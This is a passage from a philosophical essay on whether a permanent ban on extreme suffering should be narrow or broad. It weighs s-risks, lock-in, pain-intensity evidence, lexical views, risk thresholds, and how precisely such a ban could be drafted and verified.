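# Narrow or broad: how much suffering a permanent ban should cover

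## What a permanent ban on extreme suffering is and why it is proposed

A permanent ban on extreme suffering is a proposed rule that would forbid everyone, for an extremely long time to come, to cause suffering as intense as that of severe torture. Extreme suffering here means suffering that the one who undergoes it finds unbearable. Moderate suffering is bad for the one who has it but clearly less intense, as a dull toothache or a long spell of loneliness usually is. A narrow ban covers only extreme suffering, while a broad ban also covers moderate suffering. Supporters of the narrow ban want to make a single prohibition unchangeable and leave nearly every other moral question to later generations. They think people can define such a limited rule more exactly, agree on it more easily and keep it longer. The drawback is that the rule doesn't cover any lesser suffering.

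### Suffering risks and lock-in

The proposal responds to what its supporters call suffering risks, or s-risks. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. It cites published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. With populations that large, suffering could be astronomical even if it affected only a small fraction of minds. One in a billion of the minds around one such star would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

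*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes an artificial intelligence that fills the universe with severe suffering from one that wipes out humanity, and from one that keeps people as pets and stunts their future without tormenting them. An s-risk does not require a cruel agent. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks into incidental ones, which are side effects of some large undertaking, agential ones, in which someone intends the harm, and natural ones, which arise without any agent's intervention. Factory farming is the nearest precedent for the incidental kind. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion a year.

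An s-risk depends on the total amount of suffering, whereas a narrow ban concerns the intensity of single experiences. One act of torture would therefore breach the ban but would not be an s-risk. A galaxy of moderately miserable minds might contain suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", a phrase DiGiovanni takes from earlier work, without breaching the ban.

The other idea behind the proposal is lock-in, which means fixing a value, rule or institution so that it very probably lasts for an extremely long time. DiGiovanni calls the result a persistent state, a condition of the world that, once entered, lasts for a very long time, possibly forever. Treaties, constitutions and changes of power have had weaker effects of this kind. In 1494, for example, Spain and Portugal drew a line through lands that neither had mapped, and Brazilians still speak Portuguese today. Future lock-in could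 be much stronger, especially if powerful AI systems preserve the goals of whoever first controls them.

Many people who study the long-term future conclude that nobody should lock in anything yet. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the values of any time or place would be terrible in many respects if they became permanent. OPIS, an organisation that works to prevent intense suffering, answers in the post *Promoting compassionate longtermism* that the world may not have centuries for reflection, because a totalitarian regime armed with AI could lock in its own values first. The post adds that some principles are already clear, above all that extreme suffering is terrible whoever experiences it. A narrow ban looks like a compromise between these positions, because it would make permanent only the judgement people are least likely to regret and leave the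 rest open to the reflection MacAskill wants.

Another reason to act early is that parties may be more willing to agree to a ban before they know who will hold power. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers agreements about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. In its main example, two great powers have even chances of total dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase matters equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000, so both should agree to it beforehand. A side that already knows it will win has little reason to agree. Similarly, parties who do not know who will end up in power can plausibly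 all gain from a limit on what the powerful may do to the rest. Enforcing the limit is harder, and Forethought rates agreements between major powers as the least tractable of those it considers.

### A prohibition compared with a goal

An agent with the goal of reducing suffering compares all its options and takes the one that scores best, so a gain in one place can outweigh a loss in another. A prohibition removes some options before the comparison. Suppose an agent scores plans as happiness minus suffering. One plan yields 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and a more careful plan yields 900 units of happiness and no suffering. The agent picks the first plan, which scores 950 against 900, even though it counts suffering as bad. If a prohibition covers that suffering, the agent cannot choose the first plan, however much happiness it would produce.

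*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) gives the example of an AI that maximises happiness. Other things equal, it would avoid creating suffering. But if it values simulating happy minds far more than avoiding the suffering caused by building its factories and computers, it will build as recklessly as an AI that maximises paperclips. It has no reason to give up any happy simulations to prevent that suffering. Gloor suggests that an AI willing to cooperate with people who give priority to suffering might avoid most of the harm by giving up a fairly small share of the happy simulations, perhaps no more than 15%.

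A prohibition demands less than a goal in another respect, because it limits what agents cause but gives them no duty to relieve the suffering they find. Natural s-risks, such as the misery of wild animals on other planets that no one settled or seeded, could therefore continue even if everyone obeyed the ban. An advantage of this limit is that a ban on causing extreme suffering gives an agent no reason to end all sentient life, whereas an agent whose only goal was to minimise such suffering might decide that this was the surest method.

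### Gloor's fail-safe argument

Gloor's paper on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) contains the main argument for the view that avoiding the worst is easier than securing the best. Gloor first lists what a very good outcome requires. The right group of people has to build the AI that gains a decisive lead over its competitors. They have to know how to give an AI good values or make it learn them, and they need a satisfactory description of those values. They may also have to get decision theory (the theory of how a rational agent chooses) right and protect the system against failures that are hard to anticipate. Gloor gives no probabilities for these conditions. As an illustration, if four independent conditions each had a 70% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 24% of the time.

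Failures differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, so the best plan for someone who cares most about preventing suffering may be to identify the worst outcomes and avoid them, even if this does little to bring about the best one. Gloor holds that avoiding a subset of outcomes is easier than achieving one highly specific outcome, and adds that few people were working on it. DiGiovanni similarly compares the many conditions of a utopia with the relative simplicity of a massive increase in suffering, but says it is unclear whether s-risks are more solvable than other long-term problems.

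That caution seems right, because a subset of outcomes can be large and scattered. In Gloor's own survey, vast suffering can come from an AI whose makers wanted the wrong things, from a nearly successful design with one bad mistake, or from an uncontrolled AI that runs simulations containing sentient minds for its own purposes. Preventing the worst outcomes means blocking all of these routes, so it also requires several things to go right. Gloor's better argument is that engineers may need much less precise control over an AI to keep it away from the outcomes with the most suffering than to make it do exactly what they want.

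Gloor finally argues that people with very different values can support the work, since it is good or at worst "unobjectionable" on virtually all moral views. Later writers mostly agree. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopes for the world after AGI, observes that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* treats preventing vast disasters as common ground for moral theories based on consequences, duties or virtues. But people can agree that something is bad without agreeing to forbid it absolutely. As Sotala and Gloor point out, classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, would want to avoid astronomical suffering but might still accept it as the unavoidable cost of even more happiness. They can support Gloor's research without hesitation, but signing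 a ban without exceptions would mean giving up that option.

Gloor calls for "fail-safe" measures, which make an AI cause less suffering if control over it fails, but does not draft a ban. One example is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over when the main goal fails certain safety checks. Others are safety research on whichever kinds of AI would fail worst, and harmless test goals for early experiments. In the paper's scenario that most resembles a missing law, the makers of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or a galaxy and set no rules for what happens there, even though some of the owners enjoy seeing others hurt.

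### From steering to a floor

A 2026 proposal comes closer to a permanent rule. It starts from the worry that governments and AI companies may settle the terms of the long-term future within weeks, in confusion, using whatever wording is available. It therefore argues that people outside those negotiations should draft principles now and look for a moral floor, a set of outcomes that nearly everyone would agree to permanently rule out while leaving the rest of the future open. The candidates include immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever against their will, one stagnant culture everywhere, and minds built to lie about whether they are suffering. The proposal admits that some of these may be less universally accepted or less obvious than they look.

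This floor is wider than a ban on extreme suffering because it also rules out a stagnant monoculture, which might be quite comfortable. It adds permanence and the form of a rule to Gloor's argument. Critics can object that a floor settles very little, and *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns that a world could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible. A defender of the floor can accept this, because it fixes so little in order to let people go on arguing about the rest.

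### Four draft clauses

To compare narrow and broad bans one needs actual wordings. The following four are illustrations and come from no treaty.

- Clause A: No one may cause extreme suffering.
- Clause B: No one may cause severe suffering unless it is necessary for a grave purpose.
- Clause C: No one may cause avoidable suffering.
- Clause D: No one may create an artificial mind that might be able to suffer.

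All four clauses bind every person, organisation and state, and every artificial agent that can follow a rule. Under each, an agent is in breach if it knew, or could have found out with reasonable care, that its act had a substantial chance of bringing about what the clause forbids. An absolute ban needs some such threshold because almost any act has a tiny chance of contributing to someone's agony. A, B and C differ mainly in the suffering they cover. "Severe" in clause B includes the extreme level and extends some way below it.

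Clause D is a proxy ban, meaning that it prohibits something easier to observe than suffering. It covers artificial minds that would have been content, but not humans or animals.

| Case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a prisoner for amusement | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Torturing a prisoner when nothing else would save a city | Forbidden | Excepted | Open to dispute | Not covered |
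| Severe but not extreme pain in animals to test a cosmetic | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Creating mildly miserable digital workers when painless ones would do | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Creating a digital mind that might suffer but is very likely to be content | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

Clause A covers less suffering than clause B, but it forbids what it covers without exception, whereas B allows even torture if the purpose is grave enough and nothing else will achieve it. Because A has no exceptions, it would, if read literally, forbid a surgeon to amputate without anaesthetic even to save the patient's life. Any serious draft would have to deal with that case.

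### The argument for clause A

The case for making clause A permanent, in preference to a broader clause, has four premises.

1. Extreme suffering accounts for most of the badness of the suffering that the future can be expected to contain. Clause A therefore has high moral coverage, which is the share of that badness that falls under a ban.
2. Clause A is easier to specify and to verify. Different interpreters would more often sort the same cases in the same way, and outsiders could more easily find out whether anyone was breaking the rule.
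3. Permanence rewards exactness, because nobody can later repair a vague word in a rule that cannot change.
4. The silence of clause A about lesser suffering does no harm. In particular it creates no implicit licence, meaning that people do not infer from the rule that whatever it leaves out is allowed.

If all this is true, leaving moderate suffering out of a permanent clause A loses little and makes people more likely to understand the rule and keep it. Better verification would also make the rule easier to enforce, since others can only stop or deter breaches they can find.

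The writers who inspired the proposal support some of its premises more than others. The claim about coverage is easiest to accept on a lexical view, which holds that some amount of extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering. People who reject that view need evidence about how much suffering of each kind to expect. Gloor's argument supports the claim about exactness only indirectly, because a region of terrible outcomes may be easy to stay away from even if no wording can define its exact boundary. The claim about silence is new to the ban. A research programme on the worst outcomes does not permit lesser ones, but people may well read a supreme and unchangeable law as a complete list of what is forbidden. Whether clause A is the right rule to make permanent depends on whether these four premises hold.

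## What a narrow ban leaves out

The case for clause A, which bans only extreme suffering, assumes that the clause has high moral coverage, meaning that it covers a large share of the badness of expected suffering. That share depends on how many beings suffer at each intensity and how bad one case at each intensity is compared with a standard case.

Suppose for simplicity that suffering comes at only two levels. E beings suffer extremely and M beings suffer moderately, all for the same length of time, and one extreme case is as bad as w moderate ones. Then:

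moral coverage of clause A = (E × w) ÷ (E × w + M)

Suppose a future contains 10¹² beings in moderate suffering and 10⁶ in extreme suffering. If one extreme case is as bad as 100 moderate ones, the extreme suffering is equivalent to 10⁸ moderate cases, and clause A covers about 0.01% of the total badness. If one extreme case is as bad as 10⁶ moderate ones, clause A covers 50%, and at 10⁸ it covers 99%. Clause A covers more than half of the badness only if the weight of an extreme case exceeds the ratio of moderate to extreme sufferers, which here is a million. These percentages are upper limits, because clause A forbids people to cause suffering and so doesn't cover suffering that no one causes.

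Nobody knows the true weight, and averaging over the possibilities can mislead. If someone thinks weights of 100 and 10⁸ are equally likely, an extreme case weighs about 50 million on average in units of moderate suffering, which gives a coverage of 98%. In units of extreme suffering, a moderate case weighs either a hundredth or a hundred-millionth, about 0.005 on average, and coverage is 0.02%. The two calculations differ only in the unit. It is safer to calculate coverage separately for each weight and then ask how plausible each weight is.

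Real suffering also comes at more than two levels, and this matters most just below the threshold. Suppose the example also included 10⁹ beings whose suffering is severe but slightly less than extreme, with each case half as bad as an extreme one. With a weight of 10⁸ for extreme suffering, coverage would fall from 99% to 0.2%. A very high weight for the worst suffering therefore doesn't guarantee high coverage, since suffering that is almost as bad may have almost the same weight and be far more common.

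### Simple addition and its scales

The simplest way to weigh experiences against each other is to give each one a number and add the numbers up across individuals. On this view, enough moderate suffering is always worse than a given amount of extreme suffering, but the view doesn't specify how much is enough. In practice, the choice of scale often determines that in advance.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm that diseases do worldwide, weights health states from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (equivalent to being dead). The weights come from surveys in which members of the public judged short descriptions of health states. *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2023* gives a weight of 0.037 for a moderate tension-type headache and 0.441 for a migraine attack. Since no state can weigh more than 1, even torture could count for no more than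 about 27 tension-type headaches. At that maximum, clause A would cover about 0.003% of the badness in the example. The study's weights measure lost health rather than suffering, so they are poor evidence about torture, but they show how strongly a scale with a fixed maximum favours common, milder conditions.

The 0 to 10 pain scale has a similar limit. *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (Burish, Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,604 people with cluster headache, a disorder that causes repeated attacks of severe pain behind the eye. On average, respondents rated their attacks 9.7, and those who had also experienced labour pain rated it 7.2. If the numbers were proportional to intensity, a cluster headache would be only about a third more painful than labour. But 72.1% of respondents chose 10, the highest score, so the scale could not record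 how much worse their attacks were.

### Evidence on the range of pain intensity

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* that the real range is far wider than such scales suggest. They argue that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that they happen often enough to matter for policy. In 2019 they asked people on an online work platform to recall their most painful and second most painful experiences, score each from 0 to 10, and say how many times worse the worst was. They asked the same about pleasure. After removing 13 likely bots or careless answers, they had 97 respondents.

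Among the 77 people who gave clear answers about pain, the median answer was that their worst experience was twice as bad as their second worst, and the middle half of answers ranged from 1.5 to 5 times. If pains kept doubling, six or seven steps would span a hundredfold range. Of the people with comparable answers, 86% described a larger ratio between the two experiences than the ratio between their own scores for them. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy infer that people may use most of the 0–10 scale roughly in proportion to what they feel but squeeze very intense experiences together at the top, so that another tenfold difference or more could lie between 9 and 10.

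The survey was a small pilot, and the researchers accept that people may exaggerate or have trouble turning feelings into numbers. Twelve of the 77 respondents gave their second worst pain a higher score than their worst. The extrapolation could overstate the range of pain, because a person's two worst memories may be outliers that are much further apart than ordinary pains. The survey may also understate the range, because the researchers left out five answers that put the worst pain at 100 or more times the next, and few respondents are likely to have come near the limits of human pain. The paper also cites the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings on himself and thought ten honey bee stings equalled one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equalled one bullet ant sting.

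A hundredfold range would give clause A only 0.01% coverage in the example. A weight of a million requires about twenty doublings, and the survey offers no direct evidence for that many. But badness need not be proportional to intensity. If it rises with the cube of intensity, a pain 100 times as intense is a million times as bad, and coverage is 50%. Pain research can help establish the hundredfold difference in intensity, but whether to cube it is a moral judgement.

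The choice of pain threshold makes a large difference even for cluster headache, a disease known for its extreme pain. Parra-Hinojosa (2024), in *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*, simulated the attacks of 3,036 patients and scaled the results up to about 3 million sufferers worldwide. These sufferers spend an estimated 74,200 person-years in pain each year, including 46,200 at 7 or above on the 0–10 scale and 13,600 at 9 or above. A ban with a threshold at 9 would therefore cover only 18% of their time in pain, compared with 62% for a threshold at 7.

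Parra-Hinojosa then compared this burden with that of migraine, which affects about 1.16 billion people. Under an illustrative assumption about how painful migraines are, cluster headache came out worse overall only if each extra point on the scale made pain nearly six times as bad. Pain at 9 would then have 0.18 times the weight of pain at 10, and pain at 7 only 0.005 times. If the same rate holds down the whole scale, pain at 10 is several million times as bad as pain at 1. (The post's summary mentions four orders of magnitude, or ten thousand times, which does not match these weights.) The weights had to be this steep only because there is so much milder pain. When Parra-Hinojosa ignored all pain below 7, cluster headache came out worse even if each extra point made pain slightly less than twice as bad.

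### Lexical views

A defender of clause A can avoid this arithmetic by holding that the number of lesser sufferers doesn't matter. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) describes several ways to arrive at such a lexical view, the most direct of which is to hold it as a matter of theory.

Another way to defend a narrow ban is to accept that enough mild suffering would be worse in theory, but to think that the part of the universe we can affect has no room for enough of it. This requires badness to grow much faster than intensity. A single star might support 10²⁵ minds, so to outweigh mild suffering in all of them, one tortured mind's suffering must be more than 10²⁵ times as bad as the mild suffering of one mind. The ratio would have to be higher still if we count the very many stars humanity might eventually settle. No pain survey supports such a ratio, so anyone who accepts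 it does so from a conviction about how bad the worst experiences are.

Vinding also describes a weaker view, "lexicality in expectation", on which the future is likely to contain so much extreme suffering that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. Suppose the future has room for N minds, a fraction f of them suffers extremely, and extreme suffering counts w times as much as mild suffering. The extreme suffering is then worse than N minds suffering mildly only if f × N × w is greater than N, so w must be greater than 1/f. If one mind in a million suffers extremely, w must exceed a million. This view therefore depends on the same evidence about weights and numbers as simply adding up suffering does.

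Even a lexical view held as a matter of theory may support clause A less than it appears to. Vinding compares extreme suffering with mild suffering, such as mild headaches. Clause A leaves out everything below the extreme level, including years of pain or depression that people can only just bear. Someone can consistently think that a day of torture is worse than any number of headaches but not worse than any number of those years. A lexical view gives clause A nearly full coverage only if the lexical break comes at the ban's own threshold, not further down.

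### Mogensen's argument from axioms

One might hope to derive the special status of extreme suffering from more general principles. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument that looks as if it does this. It assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive (if X is at least as good as Y and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z), and that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better. It then adds two premises:

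- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- However many happy lives one adds to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living along with them makes the outcome worse.

The tortured-lives premise is that some number m of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Mogensen first argues that this holds even for a single tortured life. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2k slightly bad lives, and m tortured lives no worse than m × k, because one can replace the tortured lives one at a time without affecting the rest of the comparison. This contradicts the premise, so even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

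For any number of happy lives, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them, and one tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives. So no number of happy lives, however good, can make up for adding one tortured life.

Mogensen assumes a version of the claim that matters most for moral coverage, that torture is worse than any amount of slight badness, so the argument gives no independent reason to accept it. The argument does conclude that no amount of happiness can make up for a tortured life. If correct, this supports a different feature of clause A, its lack of exceptions for the sake of happiness. The support is only partial, because Mogensen's argument concerns whole lives, whereas clause A also forbids an hour of torture in a life that is otherwise very good.

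The premise about happy lives also implies that slight badness matters greatly when it is common enough, but clause A does not cover slight badness. Mogensen discusses chickens and wild animals as possible examples. About 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, most of them raised for meat, and a study of such birds shortly before slaughter found that around 28% had some pain from leg problems. Many wild animals die soon after birth. Mogensen thinks that if lives like these are not worth living, they may be only slightly bad. If the premise is true, their numbers alone could make the world bad on balance, and a ban limited to extreme suffering would leave most of that badness untouched.

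Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, mainly because it seems to imply that the extinction of all sentient life would be better than a future with even one tortured life. Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable helps little, because a weaker conclusion still holds for some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, which is tiny compared with an estimated 10²⁸ future people. Anyone who finds the implication unacceptable has to reject one of the two main premises. Rejecting the premise about torture means accepting that enough slightly bad lives could be as bad as billions of tortured ones, or at least not clearly better, so the numbers in the coverage formula would matter again.

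### Views that refuse to add

Another response is to question whether pain can be added up across people. If a trillion people each have a dull toothache, each of them feels only one toothache, and it is hard to say for whom the combined pain is so terrible. One can instead compare individuals one at a time and help the one who suffers most. *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) cites Joseph Mendola and Richard Ryder as defenders of a view like this, in which the worst-off moment of consciousness always has priority over less intense suffering.

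On such a view, moral coverage has no clear meaning, because there is no total amount of suffering that a ban could cover part of. Clause A would still protect those with the strongest claims, but the view doesn't support a cut-off at extreme suffering. If everyone obeyed clause A and extreme suffering disappeared, the worst remaining case of moderate suffering would have the same overriding priority that torture has now. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would therefore want the threshold to move down as conditions improve, and a permanent clause A would prevent this if nobody could change it or add to it.

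Refusing to add up suffering also has awkward results among very bad experiences. Suppose a rescuer can save one person from torture or a billion people from torture that is very slightly milder. Under strict priority for the worst-off, the rescuer must save the one. Most people who won't add up toothaches would probably still want to count the victims here.

### The continuum argument

The best-known objection to lexical views uses a chain of small steps. Vinding (2020) gives a version with heat in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*. Burning at 490°C for 10 days seems worse than burning at 500°C for one day, and burning at 480°C for 100 days seems worse still. The 45th step is 50°C for 10⁴⁵ days. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then enough time in uncomfortable heat is worse than a day at 500°C. One can build a similar chain across people by making the pain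 slightly milder and the number of sufferers much larger at each step.

Vinding objects that the heat version depends on confusing a stimulus with an experience. A person who stays at 50°C for long enough will feel far worse than uncomfortably hot, so the end of the chain may contain extreme suffering. This is a good reply to the heat example, but it doesn't answer the chain across people, where each person can have only a brief, mild experience.

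Someone who holds a lexical view can resist that chain by denying that every step makes things worse. Vinding reports that the philosopher Justin Klocksiem accepts a sharp break between discomfort and genuine pain. To show how a break could exist even though intensity changes smoothly, Vinding imagines that discomfort involves one brain circuit and genuine pain also involves a second. The faintest activity in the second circuit would change the intensity only slightly, but it would begin a new kind of badness. Another possible dividing line is the point where suffering becomes so bad that the sufferer can no longer consent to it.

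A sharp threshold can leave out suffering that is almost as bad as the suffering it covers. The blog post *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* compares a billion people who suffer barely less than extremely with one person who suffers extremely. On a lexical view with a sharp threshold, the one person's suffering is worse, no matter how many people are added to the billion. A reader replies in the comments that extreme suffering feels very different from anything below it, and that it can keep getting milder without ever leaving the extreme range, just as one can subtract 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on from 1 without ever reaching 0.2. This shows that a chain of small steps need not cross the threshold, but the point is less helpful for a ban, because many actual experiences will probably fall close to any line that lawmakers draw.

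Vinding prefers to treat lexical priority as a matter of degree. In a chain of 100 steps, each state might be lexically worse than the next to a degree of only 0.01, while the first is lexically worse than the last to the full degree of 1. If this is right, clause A's boundary falls somewhere along a gradual change. Suffering slightly below the boundary matters nearly as much as suffering slightly above it, so a ban that treats them as completely different leaves out some of what matters most on the lexical view itself.

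Another reply is that each additional mild pain adds less badness than the one before, so the total approaches a limit, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2. If all the moderate suffering in the example could never be worse than ten extreme cases, clause A would cover more than 99.99% of the badness. The obvious objection is that one person's headache doesn't become less bad because other people have headaches too. Vinding suggests that mild pains might count in full when compared with each other, and count for less only when compared with more intense pains. This view is coherent, but the main reason to accept it is that one already finds the lexical conclusion convincing.

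Even if the continuum argument succeeds, it weakens clause A less than it weakens lexical views, because the weight of extreme suffering would be finite but could still be enormous. Someone who accepts every step of the heat chain can still hold that a day at 500°C is as bad as 10⁴⁴ days of discomfort. If moderate sufferers outnumber extreme ones by a million to one, a weight far smaller than 10⁴⁴ would give clause A almost complete coverage, as long as little suffering lies just below its threshold.

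### Huemer's objection from risk

Lexical views face a separate difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers an act that would certainly do a great deal of lesser good but has some chance of violating a reason that is supposed to override every such good. In the case of suffering, the act might be releasing a drug that relieves moderate pain in millions of patients but has a small chance of causing someone agony.

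If any chance of agony rules the drug out, almost nothing is permitted, because nearly every act has some tiny chance of causing it. If only certainty rules the drug out, the overriding reason almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. Clause A takes the remaining option, a threshold of risk, so an agent is in breach only if the act had a substantial chance of causing extreme suffering. Huemer points out that several acts can each fall below such a threshold but together exceed it.

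If courts interpret "substantial" as 1% or more, a thousand independent projects that each have a 0.9% chance of causing one case of extreme suffering would all be lawful. Together they would cause nine cases on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 99.99%. The coverage formula counts those cases as covered because of their intensity, but the ban would not prevent them.

The threshold is hard to fix. If the limit applies to everyone's acts together, whether one person may act depends on the risks that strangers have already taken. Huemer notes that a similar limit on convicting the innocent would force juries to demand stronger and stronger proof as the number of past trials grew. If the limit applies instead to the risk that each potential victim faces, an agent can satisfy it by spreading the risk over more people. In Huemer's example, a soldier can end a war by shooting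 one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random and killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per victim would forbid shooting the man but permit destroying the city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Similarly, a developer could create a billion digital minds, each with a one-in-a-million risk of agony, and expect a thousand victims without exceeding a limit on the risk to any one of them. Clause A avoids this result because it applies to the chance that the whole act causes extreme suffering.

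*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can give acceptable guidance under risk if they use tools from decision theory that critics have overlooked. Vinding compares options by the expected amount of extreme suffering, so nine expected cases count as nine whether they come from one project or a thousand. This removes the problem of many small risks but brings back much of the strictness of zero tolerance, because even a tiny difference in expected extreme suffering takes priority over any amount of mild suffering. Vinding replies that people shouldn't rely on such calculations alone, because estimates of small probabilities are often wrong.

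Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority and treat every weight as finite, though it can still be very large. A probability p of a harm with weight W then counts as p × W. Either method works more naturally for a goal than for a prohibition. An agent with a goal can compare the risks of all its options, but under a prohibition each act is either permitted or forbidden, and some permitted acts will lead to extreme suffering.

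### Suffering that looks milder than it is

Counting expected cases also changes how one should think about moderate suffering. Vinding points out that observers often cannot tell how intensely someone suffers. A person with severe depression may not look very unwell, and patients who wake during an operation and feel excruciating pain may appear unconscious. The uncertainty is greater with fish and insects, and greater still with possible new kinds of sentient beings. A group that seems to suffer mildly may therefore contain some extreme suffering, and a large group may contain a lot of it.

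In one of Vinding's examples, an agent can help either a billion small beings, of kinds that each have a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger beings, of kinds that each have a 51% chance. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the expected number of beings capable of extreme suffering is 100 million among the small ones and 510,000 among the larger ones, nearly 200 times as many among the small ones. Treating the small beings as incapable of extreme suffering and the larger ones as capable would ignore this difference.

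The same reasoning applies to the future with 10¹² moderate and 10⁶ extreme sufferers. Suppose those numbers describe how the beings appear to observers, and one in every 100,000 apparently moderate sufferers is really in extreme suffering. That adds 10⁷ hidden cases to the million visible ones. With a weight of 10⁸, the text of clause A covers 99.9% of the total badness. If officials can recognise only the visible cases and so enforce the ban only there, the clause covers about 9% in practice.

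A narrow ban can miss extreme suffering that looks moderate to observers. Giving extreme suffering more weight, or even lexical priority, does not solve this problem, because the hidden cases then count for more just as the visible ones do. The more someone thinks extreme suffering matters, the more reason they have to protect beings who seem to suffer only moderately, at least until observers can better tell the two apart.

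## Whether a narrow ban is easier to define and verify

The second premise of the case for clause A is that people can define a ban on extreme suffering more exactly than a wider ban, and check it more easily. This combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. People may agree on a rule's clear cases and still disagree about where its limits are. A rule can also be exact but impossible to check. For example, a law against thinking of the number seven would be clear, but no outsider could catch anyone breaking it. And an obvious breach can go unpunished. Seismometers can detect a large underground nuclear test on the other side of the world, but they don't help other countries stop a nuclear power from testing.

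The clauses therefore need separate ratings for four properties:

- Agreement on clear cases is how widely people accept that a clause's typical cases should be forbidden.
- Specifiability is how far different interpreters of the wording would sort the same cases in the same way.
- Verifiability is how far outsiders can find out whether people are keeping the ban.
- Enforceability is how far others can stop or deter breaches once they have found them.

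These ratings are rough judgements about the clauses as drafted. Verifiability has two rows because artificial minds raise problems that humans and animals do not.

| | A: extreme suffering | B: severe suffering, unless necessary for a grave purpose | C: avoidable suffering | D: artificial minds that might suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on clear cases | High | High | Medium | Medium |
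| Specifiability | Medium | Low | Low | Medium, or high with a technical list |
| Verifiability for humans and animals | Medium | Low | Low | Not covered |
| Verifiability for artificial minds | Very low | Very low | Low | Low, or medium with a technical list |
| Enforceability | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

### Agreement on clear cases

Clause A rates high because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that nobody should torture a prisoner for amusement. It has no exceptions, so it loses the support of anyone who would torture to save a city. Clause B keeps their support and also rates high, although they may later disagree about which purposes are grave enough.

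Clause C gets only a medium rating. Hardly anyone defends pointless suffering, but many of its most common cases under the clause would come from ordinary livestock farming. Some people would call that suffering avoidable because most of us could eat something else, and others would disagree.

There is some survey evidence about clause D. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Sentience Institute survey in which 69% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs. But people give nothing up by answering an abstract question, and the post warns that AI researchers and companies may resist such a ban. It adds that people who think artificial minds would mostly have good lives are likely to doubt the case for one. Clause D therefore rates medium.

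### Rules, standards and the best degree of precision

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) separates how finely a law distinguishes between acts from when the law gets its content. A rule gets its content before people act. For example, a law might list the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply, so a factory can look up its duties in advance. A standard gets its content afterwards, as when a law forbids releasing hazardous substances and a court later decides which substances those are.

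By this test, clause A is less rule-like than its short, absolute wording suggests, because somebody still has to decide which experiences count as extreme. Drafters could make it more rule-like by listing acts, such as burning a conscious person, or by naming a body that publishes such a list. Kaplow treats a law as rule-like if everyone knows which published study the courts will follow, whatever the law's wording. Clause C leaves far more to be decided later, because whether suffering was avoidable depends on everything else the agent could have done. A list for C would have to cover nearly every human activity and the alternatives to it.

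*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can more easily find out what it requires before they act. Settling a law's content in advance is therefore worthwhile when the law will apply to many similar acts, since the drafting is done once and everyone benefits repeatedly. The torture of human beings fits this description fairly well, because the methods are known and keep recurring. For artificial minds, nobody yet knows which states to put on the list. Clause A would have to leave them to be decided later, and would lose much of the exactness that was supposed to be its advantage.

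Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, gave an early economic treatment of how precise laws should be, which Kaplow develops. A finer distinction is worth drawing if it improves people's behaviour enough to justify the effort and expense of drafting, learning and applying it. The improvement is largest where acts differ greatly in harm, so anyone who gives agony a much higher weight than discomfort has good reason to separate them in law. But courts must be able to tell which side of the line a case falls on. Kaplow observes that if they sort cases largely at random, the effect is much the same as if the law had never drawn the distinction.

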